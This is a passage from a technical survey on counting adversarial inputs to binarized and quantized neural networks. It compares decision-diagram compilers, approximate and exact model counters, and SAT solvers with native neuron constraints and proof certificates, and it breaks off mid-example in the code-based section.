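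Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that, for a given order of tests, every function has exactly one fully merged diagram. The three-input network used earlier to explain encodings has six neurons, but its diagram has three nodes, which test the third bit, then the first, then the second. The version with three neurons forced on permanently has the same diagram, so comparing the diagrams proves that the tampering did not change the network's output for any input.

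### Why diagrams grow

With several neurons, the size of a decision diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the inputs. Suppose a network has 40 input bits in 20 pairs and outputs 1 when both bits of at least one pair are on. A diagram that tests the pairs one after another needs 40 nodes. One that tests the first bit of every pair and then all the second bits needs 2,097,150 nodes, because it has to distinguish every combination of first bits. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

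The number of neurons in the first hidden layer also affects the diagram's size. After t bits, a neuron with weights of +1 and −1 depends on those bits only through how many agree with its weights, from 0 to t. For a layer of m neurons, the diagram may therefore have to distinguish up to (t + 1)^m combinations of these counts. Halfway through a 64-bit input, that is at most about 39 million for five neurons. For ten neurons, the formula gives more than the 4.3 billion possible settings of the first 32 bits, so it no longer guarantees that any of those settings share a node. Later layers depend on the input only through the first, so they cannot make the finished diagram exceed this bound.

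Some growth in diagram size is unavoidable. If a program could always build a small diagram quickly, exact counting would be efficient, which the #P-hardness results make very unlikely.

### Learning the diagram by asking questions

Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi published the first of the three lines of work in 2019. They adapted Dana Angluin's method for learning automata, in which a learner makes membership and equivalence queries. In a membership query, the learner asks for the class of a single input. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current diagram agrees with the network everywhere in the region around the given input.

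A SAT solver answers the equivalence queries. It takes one formula each for the diagram, the network and the region, and looks for an input in the region on which the diagram and the network give different outputs. If it finds one, the learner uses it to correct the diagram. If it proves that none exists, the diagram is exact within the region.

Zhang and colleagues count n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log m membership queries, where n is the number of nodes in the final diagram and m is the number of variables. A diagram with 10,000 nodes therefore takes about 600 million membership queries and 10,000 equivalence queries, each of which is a call to the solver.

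The largest case that Zhang and colleagues cite is a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, which took 403 seconds for a budget of six flips. Trying all 83,278,001 inputs within that budget would take 83 seconds at the million inputs per second assumed earlier, so the method was slower than enumeration on a problem of this size. The work did show that one diagram could be used to find several things, including the number of counterexamples, their probability and what they have in common.

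### Compiling neurons into a circuit

In 2020 the same three researchers, with Weijia Shi, replaced learning with direct construction. They compile each neuron separately and combine the results into a circuit for the whole network. Their algorithm for a single neuron slows down as the weights have more digits, like the earlier dynamic program that filled in a table of total drops. For the neuron with drops of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 7, each cell of such a table where the outcome is still undecided becomes a node. The resulting diagram has eight nodes, and counting on it again gives 19 attacks out of 32 inputs.

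To prepare the circuit for counting, Shi and the others convert it into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), which generalizes a BDD. A BDD node branches on a single bit, while an SDD node can branch on several conditions about a group of bits, with exactly one condition true for any input. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) notes that every BDD can be turned into an SDD in linear time, and that some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large BDDs.

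Converting the circuit is still the slowest step, because combining two SDDs can take time proportional to the product of their sizes. The 2023 paper therefore tries to shrink the circuit beforehand by building more compact diagrams for the individual neurons. Each diagram node becomes four gates and a variable in the circuit, so using fewer nodes makes the circuit smaller.

Shi and the others used the finished diagram to measure robustness over all possible inputs instead of around one image. The robustness of an input is the smallest number of bit flips that changes its class, and the robustness of the network is the average over all 2^n inputs. One way to compute it starts with the diagram for class 0. Swapping the two edges of every node that tests a given bit produces a diagram of the inputs that fall into class 0 when that bit is flipped. Doing this for every bit and combining the results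 with the original diagram gives the inputs within one flip of class 0. Each repetition extends the distance by one flip. In the three-input network, seven of the eight inputs are one flip from the other class and 000 is two flips away, so the average is 9/8.

Two networks trained on the same handwritten digits were both very accurate, but their robustness differed widely. Like the trojan counts in the previous section, the average robustness gives random patterns of pixels the same weight as digits.

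### Composing the layers

BDD4BNN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, builds the diagram directly from the network's structure and restricts it to inputs within the noise budget from the start. It works in four steps, shown here on the earlier three-input network with 111 as the original input and k = 1.

1. It builds the diagram of the perturbation set, which contains 111, 011, 101 and 110.
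2. It builds a diagram that links these inputs to the outputs of the first hidden layer. The first three inputs turn on all five neurons, and 110 turns off v₅.
3. It discards the inputs and keeps the set of hidden patterns that can occur, which has two members instead of 32. The diagram for the next layer only has to be right on these two.
4. It joins the diagrams of successive layers and eliminates the hidden variables between them, which leaves one diagram over the input bits for each class. Here the diagram for class 0 contains only 110, so the adversarial count is 1.

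For ten classes, the last layer takes 90 comparisons, nine for each class. If classes tie, the network picks the first of them. The adversarial count is the size of the perturbation set minus the number of inputs in the diagram of the true class.

The tool splits each layer's neurons in half, recursively builds a diagram for each half, and combines the two. This gives the same diagram as adding one neuron at a time, but was about twice as fast in preliminary tests.

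Zhang and colleagues trained 12 BNNs on MNIST digits resized to between 9 and 784 black-or-white pixels. They tested eight of the networks on ten images, one per digit, with budgets of two to six flips. Each case ran on one processor core of a machine with 128 GB of memory, with a limit of eight hours. The table gives the average times for seven of these networks, along with the time it would take to try every input at a million per second.

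| Inputs: hidden layers | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100: 50 | 0.25 s | 4.2 s | 1.8 min | 38 min | 4.9 h, 5 unsolved |
| 100: 100 | 0.65 s | 23 s | 11 min | 4.8 h, 1 unsolved | all unsolved |
| 100: 50, 20 | 0.14 s | 2.0 s | 45 s | 19 min | 3.5 h, 1 unsolved |
| 100: 100, 50 | 2.0 s | 63 s | 24 min | 4.7 h, 4 unsolved | all unsolved |
| 100: 50, 30, 30 | 0.30 s | 4.9 s | 1.7 min | 32 min | 5.7 h, 5 unsolved |
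| *100: trying all* | 0.005 s | 0.17 s | 4.1 s | 79 s | 21 min |
| 784: 30, 50, 50, 50 | 5.5 s | 5.7 s | 6.6 s | 12 s | 4.0 min |
| 784: 50, 50, 50, 50 | 12 s | 13 s | 17 s | 6.7 min | 3.1 h, 1 unsolved |
| *784: trying all* | 0.3 s | 80 s | 4.4 h | 28 days | 10 years |

On the 100-pixel images, enumeration would have been faster than BDD4BNN for every network and every budget in the table. The diagrams hardly compress these sets. For the network with one layer of 100 neurons, BDD4BNN held an average of 5,295 nodes with a budget of two flips, more than the 5,051 inputs in the set. With a budget of four flips, it held one node for every 2.6 inputs.

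On the 784-pixel images, the diagrams have far fewer nodes than there are inputs to check from four flips on. At six flips, the network that starts with 30 neurons needed 2.9 million nodes for 3.2 × 10^14 inputs, about one node per 110 million inputs. This is likely because six flips change a neuron's number of agreeing inputs by at most six, and with 784 inputs many neurons are further than that from their threshold, so few hidden patterns can occur. Eight of the ten images also had no adversarial example within six flips on this network.

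Zhang and colleagues conclude that running time probably depends most on the number of neurons per layer, and that the effect of extra layers varies. The table fits this, since the network with layers of 50, 30 and 30 took less time at five flips than the one with a single layer of 50.

Without a noise budget, the method can handle only much smaller networks. It took three hours and 153 million diagram nodes for a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, and it did not finish in eight hours for one with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons. Checking every input is infeasible for the second network, which has 2^64 possible inputs. For the first, it would take 19 hours at a million inputs per second, and a network that small could be checked many times faster.

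### How close NPAQ's estimates were

Exact counts can be used to check approximate ones. Zhang and colleagues ran NPAQ with its default settings (τ = 0.8, δ = 0.2) on four of their networks, with the same ten images and budgets of two to four flips. BDD4BNN solved all 120 cases and NPAQ solved 115. The counts below are averages over the images that NPAQ solved.

| Inputs: hidden layers | Flips | NPAQ's estimate | Exact count | NPAQ's time | BDD4BNN's time |
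|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100: 100 | 2 | 875 | 1,806 | 4.5 min | 0.65 s |
| 100: 100 | 3 | 39,587 | 65,054 | 15 min | 23 s |
| 100: 100 | 4 | 1,023,798 | 1,501,691 | 64 min | 11 min |
| 100: 50, 20 | 2 | 1,601 | 2,261 | 3.1 min | 0.14 s |
| 100: 50, 20 | 3 | 66,562 | 64,372 | 6.6 min | 2.0 s |
| 100: 50, 20 | 4 | 1,636,070 | 1,829,103 | 31 min | 45 s |
| 100: 100, 50 | 2 | 1,214 | 1,406 | 6.1 min | 2.0 s |
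| 100: 100, 50 | 3 | 51,464 | 42,901 | 63 min | 63 s |
| 784: 30, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 12,083 | 28,736 | 64 min | 5.5 s |

BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew. On the network with one layer of 100 neurons, it was 416 times faster at two flips, 40 times faster at three and 5 times faster at four. At five flips, the two tools are probably about even on networks whose first layer has 100 neurons. BDD4BNN left one of ten images unsolved after eight hours, while in the 2019 experiments NPAQ solved all 30 images for a network of the same shape within 24 hours. NPAQ is far ahead on very large input sets, since it handled most of the trojan questions, which involve 2^96 inputs.

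Of the 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the promised factor of 1.8. Nineteen were too high and seven too low. Zhang and colleagues point out that 77% is below the promised 80%, but chance could easily explain a shortfall of three cases.

NPAQ looks less accurate when the cases with no adversarial examples are excluded. The safe distances that Zhang and colleagues report for each image imply that 36 of the 115 cases have none, and a correct run of NPAQ returns exactly zero for those. If it did so, only 53 of the other 79 estimates (67%) were within range. If each estimate had an 80% chance of being within range, a result that poor would occur less than one time in a hundred. In the last row of the table, too, only two of the ten images have any adversarial examples, and the total estimate is too low by a factor of 2.4, so at least one of the two estimates must have been out of range.

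This doesn't prove that the method's guarantee is false, because the XOR bug that Tan and colleagues later found may have affected these runs. The two tools may also have counted slightly different sets, for example by treating ties or misclassified images differently.

The exact results contain an error too. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the published average share of adversarial inputs at four flips is 97%. But the safe distances in the same paper imply a share of 3% or less for four of the ten images, so the average cannot exceed about 61%. The table above omits that row.

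The averages are also less informative about robustness than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues count every nearby input that the network doesn't assign to the true class, which inflates the count around any image that the network already gets wrong. The four networks misclassify four, six, three and one of the ten images, and their average adversarial fractions at two flips are 36%, 45%, 28% and 9%. Much of this is ordinary test error, which averaging only over correctly classified images would remove.

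### What else a finished diagram can answer

Building the diagram accounts for nearly all of the running time. In the robustness experiments, the remaining analysis usually took less than ten seconds, so further questions about the same region take little extra time.

One such question is which wrong class the adversarial examples get. A designer may tolerate a dog labelled as a cat but not a tree labelled as a car. Since BDD4BNN builds one diagram per class, it can count the adversarial examples in each wrong class separately. The network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons labels most adversarial examples around the images of a 1 and a 5 as a 3. The 784-pixel network that starts with 30 neurons labels every adversarial example within two flips of the 1 as a 2.

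A program can also list the attacks by following every path to "yes", without calling a solver for each one. It can draw attacks uniformly at random by choosing each edge in proportion to the count beneath it, and weight them by replacing the counts with probabilities. If a faulty channel flips each of network B's five bits with a probability of 1%, one pass over the diagram's eight nodes gives an error rate of about 0.1%. The adversarial fraction at k = 2, which treats all inputs as equally likely, is 62.5%. An exact diagram can remove that assumption, provided that the flips are independent and the region covers all the flips that matter.

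Diagrams also show which features decide the label. An essential feature is a bit value that all inputs of a class share. In the three-input network, every input of class 1 has the third bit on. A prime implicant is a minimal set of bit values that forces the class whatever the other bits are. Class 1 has two in this network: the first and third bits on, and the second and third bits on. Zhang and colleagues took the images within four flips of a 1 and computed essential features for those that their largest network labels 2 or 5. For prime implicants, they let only the 28 pixels of the top row change and found sets of pixels in that row that guarantee a wrong label.

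The tool can also search for the largest budget at which the adversarial fraction stays below a limit. If the starting budget is too large, it intersects the finished diagrams with smaller regions. If the fraction is still below the limit, it builds diagrams only for the inputs exactly one flip further out and adds them to the existing ones. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons and the image of a 2, the largest budget was one flip when no adversarial examples were allowed and four flips when up to 3% were allowed. The search completed in 74 of 80 cases. It finds only a local maximum, because the fraction can fall as the budget grows. This happens, for example, when a network gets every input one flip away wrong and all others right.

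### The limit so far

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the tool, renamed it BNNQuanalyst, and added tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They tried using several processor cores at three levels: within single operations on diagrams, within the construction of a layer, and across the whole network. The first two significantly sped up large cases, but the third did not.

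The largest networks were the same as in 2021, with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The 2021 times may explain why more cores help so little. Where BDD4BNN still solved at least nine of the ten images, the last added flip multiplied the average time by 11 to 27, so sixteen cores would allow about one more flip even if they split the work perfectly.

In an undated talk, *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, Narodytska put the limit for compiling networks into BDDs or SDDs at under 10,000, compared with under 51,000 for approximate counting and under 200,000 for SAT solvers with very small budgets. These numbers appear to be parameter counts. For small budgets, BDD4BNN went well beyond the limit for diagrams, as its largest network has about 47,000 weights. But 39,200 of those weights are in the first layer, which has only 50 neurons. With 100 neurons in the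 first layer and 100 input pixels, the tool ran out of memory on every image at six flips.

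## 2020 to 2026: solvers and networks designed for counting

BDD4BNN reached its limit on networks with a wide first layer, and NPAQ spent nearly all its time solving its formulas. From 2020 on, some researchers trained networks that translate into shorter formulas, and others built solvers that take neurons directly as input, without translating them into clauses.

### Why clauses became the bottleneck

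Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the size of the CNF formula. Each neuron adds helper variables and clauses at least in proportion to the number of its inputs, so a few hundred neurons can produce millions of both. NPAQ's formulas reached that size for networks with at most about 500 input bits and neurons.

The logical form of a neuron is a second difficulty. A solver progresses by working out which values its earlier choices force, and a neuron forces little until its output is known. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three inputs a, b and c. Suppose at least two of the literals NOT a, NOT b and c must be true, and a is on. Then b must be off and c must be on. But in a network, the neuron's output v is on if and only if at least two of the literals are true. Until v is known,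 b and c can take any values, so the solver has to guess, and it may make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction.

### Training networks for the solver

Narodytska and colleagues changed the training rather than the solver. Training a BNN normally stores a real number for each weight and uses only its sign. They set the weight to 0 whenever that number was close to zero, which removes the input from the neuron. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 whose last two weights are set to 0 copies its first input and needs no counter.

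They applied this to networks with 784 input bits and hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. These networks have 623,000 weights, 3 to 10 times as many as those in earlier work on BNN formulas. Sparsification left between 32,000 and 41,000 weights. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4% on handwritten digits, but rose from 82.1% to 84.1% on images of clothing and from 74.3% to 78.2% on digits over photographs.

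Their second change was to encourage stable neurons, whose output cannot change within the noise budget. For example, consider the three-input network from the section on encodings, around the input 111 with k = 1. A single flip lowers a neuron's number of true literals by at most one. Neurons v₁ to v₄ each have one more true literal than they need, so they stay on, and only v₅ can switch off. The encoder can therefore replace the other four with constants, and the network's output is then v₅. Narodytska and colleagues compute their bounds from the range of each pixel instead of a number of flips, and add a term to the training objective that rewards stability. About 40% of the neurons became stable on average.

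They also estimated adversarial counts with a version of ApproxMC, allowing 600 seconds per image. Each pixel could change by up to five grey levels. The table gives the average adversarial fraction, then the share of attackable images for which the counter finished. "L1" is a standard training penalty that pushes more weights towards zero.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Digits over photographs |
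|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 4%, 71% finished | 4%, 87% finished | 17%, 95% finished |
| Sparse, stable | 5%, 70% | 6%, 89% | 16%, 93% |
| Sparse, L1 | 7%, 100% | 7%, 87% | 17%, 98% |
| Sparse, L1, stable | 5%, 95% | 6%, 98% | 16%, 94% |

These are fractions of bit patterns rather than grey images, because these networks also begin by turning every pixel into a bit. The averages leave out every image that has no attack. If those images count as zero, the stable network is the worse one in the last two rows for digits, with an average of about 2.2% compared with about 0.9% for the other network. The solver found attacks on 43 of 100 images for the stable network and on 13 of 100 for the other. Leaving out the images without an attack makes stability seem to lower the fraction from 7% to 5%.

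Narodytska and colleagues contrast their ten-minute limit with the 24 hours that NPAQ had for networks of about 50,000 parameters. The comparison is rough because the two experiments use different noise budgets and images. The counts are also for networks trained to be countable, so applying this approach to a network already in use means replacing it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found that the location of the zeros also matters. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so each filter weight appears in the formula once for every position. Setting small weights to zero mostly removed weights from the last layers, which have the most. In a small network for digits, 16% of the weights in the first layer were zero and 84% in the third. Jia and Rinard instead trained a separate on/off switch for each weight, which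 made 83% to 92% of the weights in every layer zero. The total share of zeros rose only from 81% to 84%, but the average time to determine whether an attack exists fell from 756 seconds to 0.002.

Jia and Rinard also penalized neurons with a high threshold b, where the neuron's condition is "at most b literals are true". A low b needs fewer helpers and makes the neuron more predictable. If 20 literals took their values from coin flips, "at most 10" would hold 59% of the time and "at most 5" only 2%. On a larger network for digits, the penalty reduced the average b from 148 to about 3. The average solving time on 40 images fell from 2,443 seconds, with most images hitting the one-hour limit, to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3% on the digits and from 53.9% to 35.2% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Jia and Rinard report only whether attacks exist, so we don't yet know how much their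 training would help a counter.

### Filters small enough to tabulate

Benamira and colleagues avoid thresholds in the hidden layers. Each filter in their truth-table networks takes at most nine bits as input, so a program can run it on every possible input pattern, at most 512, and record which ones turn it on. The formula uses only this table, so the filter's weights can be any real numbers.

Their example is a filter that covers a 2 × 2 square of pixels, with weights 10, −1, 3 and −5. Its score is 10x₀ − x₁ + 3x₂ − 5x₃, and the filter is on when the score is above zero. Each cell below gives the score with x₁ off and with x₁ on.

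| x₂ | x₃ | x₀ off | x₀ on |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0, −1 | 10, 9 |
| off | on | −5, −6 | 5, 4 |
| on | off | 3, 2 | 13, 12 |
| on | on | −2, −3 | 8, 7 |

The filter is on for 10 of the 16 patterns: all eight with x₀ on, and the two with x₀ off, x₂ on and x₃ off. The weight of −1 never changes the outcome, so x₁ drops out. What remains is

x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃)

To state that the output v is on if and only if this holds takes four clauses:

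- NOT v OR x₀ OR x₂
- NOT v OR x₀ OR NOT x₃
- v OR NOT x₀
- v OR NOT x₂ OR x₃

The translation of a filter uses no helper variables, and each input pattern allows exactly one value of v, so the translation preserves the count without projection.

A table simplifies further once the noise budget is fixed, because each bit of the binarized image is then either certain or one the attacker can change. If x₀ is certainly on, the filter is on and disappears from the formula. If x₀ is certainly off and x₂ certainly on, the filter reduces to NOT x₃. For digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas have about 4,000 clauses and 1,000 variables. Benamira and colleagues give 21,000 clauses and 48,000 variables for Jia and Rinard's network, and report a higher verified accuracy for their own, 86.2% against 77.6%.

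All of these results are for yes/no verification, and Benamira and colleagues do not use the tables to count. A counter would still have to handle the last layer, which compares class scores that add up hundreds or thousands of filter outputs. Writing that comparison as clauses brings back the helper variables and links filters that are otherwise nearly independent. The limit of nine bits is also hard to raise. A version for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has filters that take 48 input bits and reaches an accuracy of 45.9%. A full table for one such filter has 2.8 × 10^14 rows, and Benamira and colleagues could not verify the network.

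### Solvers that read neurons directly

Modern SAT solvers repeatedly guess the value of a variable, work out which other values the guess forces (called propagation), and, when they reach a contradiction, add a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible for it. Propagation works with any kind of constraint, not only clauses, as long as the solver can tell which values the constraint forces and why.

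Jia and Rinard used this to build MiniSatCS, an extension of an older solver called MiniSat. It stores a neuron as a single constraint, "v is on if and only if at least k of these n literals are true", or the mirror image with "at most". The solver needs to know only how many of the literals are already true (t) and how many are still undecided (u). Four rules cover everything:

| What the solver knows | What follows |
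|---|---|
| t is at least k | v is on |
| t + u is less than k | v is off |
| v is on and t + u equals k | all undecided literals are true |
| v is off and t equals k − 1 | all undecided literals are false |

For example, if a neuron has 100 literals and k = 60, v must be off once 41 literals are false, because at most 59 can then be true. The solver detects this using two numbers that it updates whenever a literal gets a value. The sequential counter would need up to 6,000 helper variables to do the same.

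On one digit-recognition network, MiniSatCS took 0.7 seconds per image on average. MiniSat took 226 seconds with the neurons written out as clauses, and two other solvers that accept sums of literals took 34 and 147 seconds. MiniSatCS was faster than every alternative in all of Jia and Rinard's comparisons, by factors ranging from 1.35 to about 5,100.

Yang and colleagues built a successor, CryptoMiniSat-BNN. One improvement is that it learns shorter clauses. Suppose a neuron with k = 50 has to be off, but 70 of its literals are already true. MiniSatCS explains the contradiction with all 70 literals, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN uses only 50, since any 50 are enough. The shorter clause excludes more combinations, so the solver runs into fewer similar contradictions.

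### Neurons and XORs in one solver

The more important change for counting is that CryptoMiniSat-BNN also handles the long random XORs that ApproxMC needs, by combining them as a system of equations. For example, if an odd number of a, b and c are on, and an odd number of a, b and d are on, then c and d must be equal.

A small formula from the paper uses all three types of constraint. It has three input bits a, b and c and one neuron v:

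- a OR NOT b
- NOT a OR c
- NOT v
- v is on if and only if at least two of a, NOT b and c are true
- an odd number of a, b and c are on

Without the last line, the formula has exactly one solution, in which everything is off. The XOR divides the eight inputs into an odd cell and an even cell, and the solution is in the even cell. The solver must prove that the odd cell is empty.

It might begin by guessing that c is on. Since v is off, at most one of a, NOT b and c can be true, so a must be off and b on. That contradicts the first clause, so c must be off. The second clause then forces a off, and the first forces b off. The XOR fails because it needs an odd number of bits on and none are, so there is no solution.

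Yang and colleagues put this solver inside ApproxMC to build ApproxMC-BNN, which they describe as the first model counter that accepts neurons without translating them into another form. ApproxMC-BNN's estimates have the same (τ, δ) guarantee as ApproxMC's, because the proof of that guarantee does not depend on how the solver represents the formula.

### Certificates

If a solver claims that no attack exists, or a counter claims that a cell contains exactly 40 solutions, the only evidence is that the program found no others. A certificate makes this checkable. The solver writes down each clause it derived and the constraints it used, and a separate, much simpler program checks every step. For the small formula, the record looks like this:

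| Step | Derived clause | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT a OR NOT c | the neuron, with v off |
| 2 | b OR NOT c | the neuron, with v off |
| 3 | NOT c | steps 1 and 2, first clause |
| 4 | NOT a | step 3, second clause |
| 5 | NOT b | step 4, first clause |
| 6 | a OR b OR c | the XOR |
| 7 | contradiction | steps 3 to 6 |

Standard formats for such records cover only clauses, so they cannot justify steps 1 and 2, and nobody could check MiniSatCS's proofs that a network has no attack. Yang and colleagues extended the format with steps for neurons and wrote a checker for it. They proved the checker correct by machine, down to the code the processor runs.

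The certificate for a count lists the number of XORs in each round and the solutions in the chosen cell. A second program checks that these are solutions, has the solver prove again that the cell contains no others, and passes that proof to the checker. Earlier certificates for CNF formulas worked the same way but had to list a value for every variable, including helper variables. For a formula with 3.5 million variables, one solution takes 0.4 megabytes even at one bit per variable, and a cell can hold 72 solutions. When neurons are stored directly, a solution takes about 500 bits.

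The certificates uncovered a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron is off, the solver rewrites its constraint. For example, "fewer than two of a, b and c are on" becomes "at least two of NOT a, NOT b and NOT c are true". The solver flipped the literals but not the records it used to update its two counters. If a turned out to be off, one of the two required literals would be true, and one of b and c could still be on. With the old records, the solver would have treated NOT a as false and concluded that b and c must both be off, which excludes two valid inputs.

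An error like this can make a solver miss attacks and a counter return too low a number, and nothing in the output would look wrong. Yang and colleagues write that conventional testing would hardly have found this particular error, which they fixed before running their experiments.

A certificate does not cover the translation of the trained network into a formula, so a wrong rounding or a forgotten tie there would go unnoticed, although one constraint per neuron is much easier to inspect than thousands of clauses. It also does not check that the random bits are actually random. Nor does it make an estimate more precise, since it confirms only that the program followed the procedure to which the guarantee applies.

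### Finding against counting on 960 formulas

Yang and colleagues tested their tools on the 960 robustness formulas that Baluta and colleagues published in 2019, so finding an attack and counting attacks can be compared on identical problems. In the main comparison, each program had 4 gigabytes of memory and, for each formula, up to 500 seconds to find an attack or 5,000 seconds to count attacks.

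The published scores count each unfinished formula as taking twice the time limit. The last column instead gives each program's average time on the formulas it finished.

| Program | Task | Reads neurons as | Finished | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | find one attack | neurons | 960 | 1 second |
| MiniSatCS | find one attack | neurons | 960 | 3 seconds |
| Ganak | exact count | clauses | 424 | 25 minutes |
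| PBCount | exact count | weighted sums | 0 | – |
| ApproxMC | estimate | clauses | 770 | 13 minutes |
| ApproxMC-PB | estimate | weighted sums | 816 | 5 minutes |
| ApproxMC-BNN | estimate | neurons | 868 | 3 minutes |

CryptoMiniSat-BNN took at most 75 seconds per formula to determine whether an attack existed, while MiniSatCS took up to 309 seconds. For 125 formulas there was no attack, so the solver alone gives the exact count of zero. For the other 835, finding one attack took seconds at most, but the best counter left 92 formulas unfinished after 83 minutes each, and the best exact counter left 536. Even an estimate requires many searches, because the solver has to list every solution in each cell.

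The programs that estimate counts rank in the order one would expect if clauses are the problem. Weighted sums (pseudo-Boolean constraints) are an intermediate option that encodes each neuron as two inequalities, with no helper variables. The neuron "v if and only if at least two of a, b and c" becomes a + b + c + 2 · (NOT v) ≥ 2 and a + b + c ≤ 1 + 2v. If v is on, the first inequality requires at least two true inputs and the second is always satisfied. If v is off, the first is always satisfied and the second allows at most one true input.

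The new tools had a much larger lead when the solvers also wrote certificates, with a memory limit of 16 gigabytes. ApproxMC-BNN finished 832 of the 960 formulas, and the checker confirmed 827 of them, or 86% of the total. The older route through clauses finished 663, but the checker finished checking only 41 of those. On the formulas that both routes certified, the new one was 218 times faster on average. The new solver proved all 125 formulas without an attack and its checker confirmed 124, while the older routes reached 77 and 67.

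All estimates used NPAQ's default settings (τ = 0.8, δ = 0.2), so for an estimate of 20,000, the true count is between about 11,100 and 36,000, except in at most one in five runs, where it falls outside the range. Certified counts can be outside the range just as often.

Enumeration would have outperformed all of these counters. At the speed assumed earlier, trying every input for all 960 formulas would take less than three hours, and no formula would take longer than 80 seconds. Ganak finished fewer than 600 formulas, even though the attacker may flip at most two bits in 600 of the 960.

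The advantage of native neurons should therefore appear on larger images or budgets, where enumeration fails, but Yang and colleagues did not test those. They also did not try the sparse networks with low thresholds on which MiniSatCS was fastest, so no one knows how much combining the two remedies would help.

### Ganak and the other exact counters

Ganak is called a "probabilistic exact" counter. Like many exact counters, it stores the counts of parts of the formula that it has already processed. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) describes it as a version of an earlier counter, SharpSAT, with a probabilistic store. Ganak stores a short code computed from each part with a random function, instead of the part itself. This saves memory, but two different parts can have the same code, and Ganak then uses the wrong count.

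The probability of this is small, and the user can limit it. With 64-bit codes and a billion stored parts, the chance that at least two codes coincide is about 3%. With 128-bit codes it is negligible. Ganak's guarantee therefore has a δ but no τ. Its answer is either exactly right or, rarely, wrong by an unknown amount, whereas ApproxMC's answer is nearly always somewhat off.

Ganak may not be the best exact counter for network formulas. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) reports on a yearly contest in which programs count solutions of formulas from many fields. In the 2022 track for projected counting, Ganak solved 83 formulas when allowed to approximate but only 56 in its exact configuration, which put it third among the exact programs. In 2023, the exact programs D4 and GPMC solved 71 and 67 formulas, and Ganak solved 64 with the help of a program that simplifies formulas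 first. Yang and colleagues did not include D4 or GPMC in their comparison, so exact counters may be able to solve more than 424 of the 960 formulas. They also turned off the simplifying program for their own tools because it did badly on network formulas.

PBCount failed completely, even though weighted sums describe a neuron compactly. It builds decision diagrams, so it probably met the same obstacle as BDD4BNN, but without starting from the small set of inputs within the noise budget as BDD4BNN does. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2024) reports that its successor, PBCount2, solved 1,957 problems within an hour each, compared with 1,398 for D4 and 1,315 for GPMC. The problems came from auctions, knapsacks with several limits and the placement of sensors. PBCount2's lead was largest on the knapsacks, where it solved 709, compared with 321 for D4 and 366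 for GPMC. A single neuron with unequal weights is also a knapsack problem, but a network contains hundreds of neurons that all depend on the same inputs, and the paper includes no networks.

*gDMC* (2026) spreads one count over many machines, and idle processors take over parts of the search from busy ones. As with BDD4BNN, extra processors would probably allow only a slightly larger noise budget.

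Exact counts can also have certificates. Yang and colleagues cite work by Randal Bryant and others (2025), who start from a program that compiles a formula into a graph, much like a decision diagram, whose solutions can be counted in one pass. The certificate contains the graph and a proof that it has the same solutions as the formula. A checker that has been proven correct verifies the proof and then does the count, so the result depends on neither the compiler nor any random bits. For a neural network, the compiler would first have to finish, and exact counters most often fail at this step on formulas of this kind.

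## From 2021: counting through a network's program code

Most of the exact counts so far are for binarized networks. Small devices more often run quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits, commonly eight. *QEBVerif* (2022) gives the example of Tesla's driving chip, which stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers. A quantized network is an ordinary program that adds, multiplies and compares whole numbers. Software engineers already had tools that turn programs into logical constraints, and from 2021 researchers used these tools to count adversarial examples in quantized networks.

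### How the number of bits changes the count

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines a fixed-point format with b bits, f of them after the binary point, as the fractions n/2^f, where n is an integer from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. Eight bits with four after the point give the values from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. The definition also includes a rounding rule and a rule for results too large for the format, since two devices with the same number of bits can differ in both.

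Rounding the weights alone can change an adversarial count. Suppose a trained neuron has weights 0.3 and 0.45 for two whole-number inputs a and b, and the network outputs class 1 when 0.3a + 0.45b is greater than 2. The original input is a = b = 2, which belongs to class 0. The values a and b may each change by up to 2, so the perturbation set has 25 members.

| Bits after the point | Stored weights | Adversarial count |
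|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.3125 and 0.4375 | 7 |
| no rounding | 0.3 and 0.45 | 7 |

The count falls and then rises again as the format gets finer. In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that the yes/no answer to whether a network is robust can also change in either direction as precision increases. A count for the original network is therefore a poor guide to how many inputs fool its 8-bit version.

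If the inputs use the same number format as the weights, a finer format also puts more inputs in the perturbation set, so only the fraction the network gets wrong can be compared across formats.

### From C code to clauses

*QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) translates a trained model into a C program. It gives the program to CBMC, a tool that normally searches C programs for errors, and passes the formula that CBMC produces to a model counter.

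An invented network with two inputs and one hidden unit shows the steps. Its program is

```
h = 2*x - y;
if (h < 0) h = 0;
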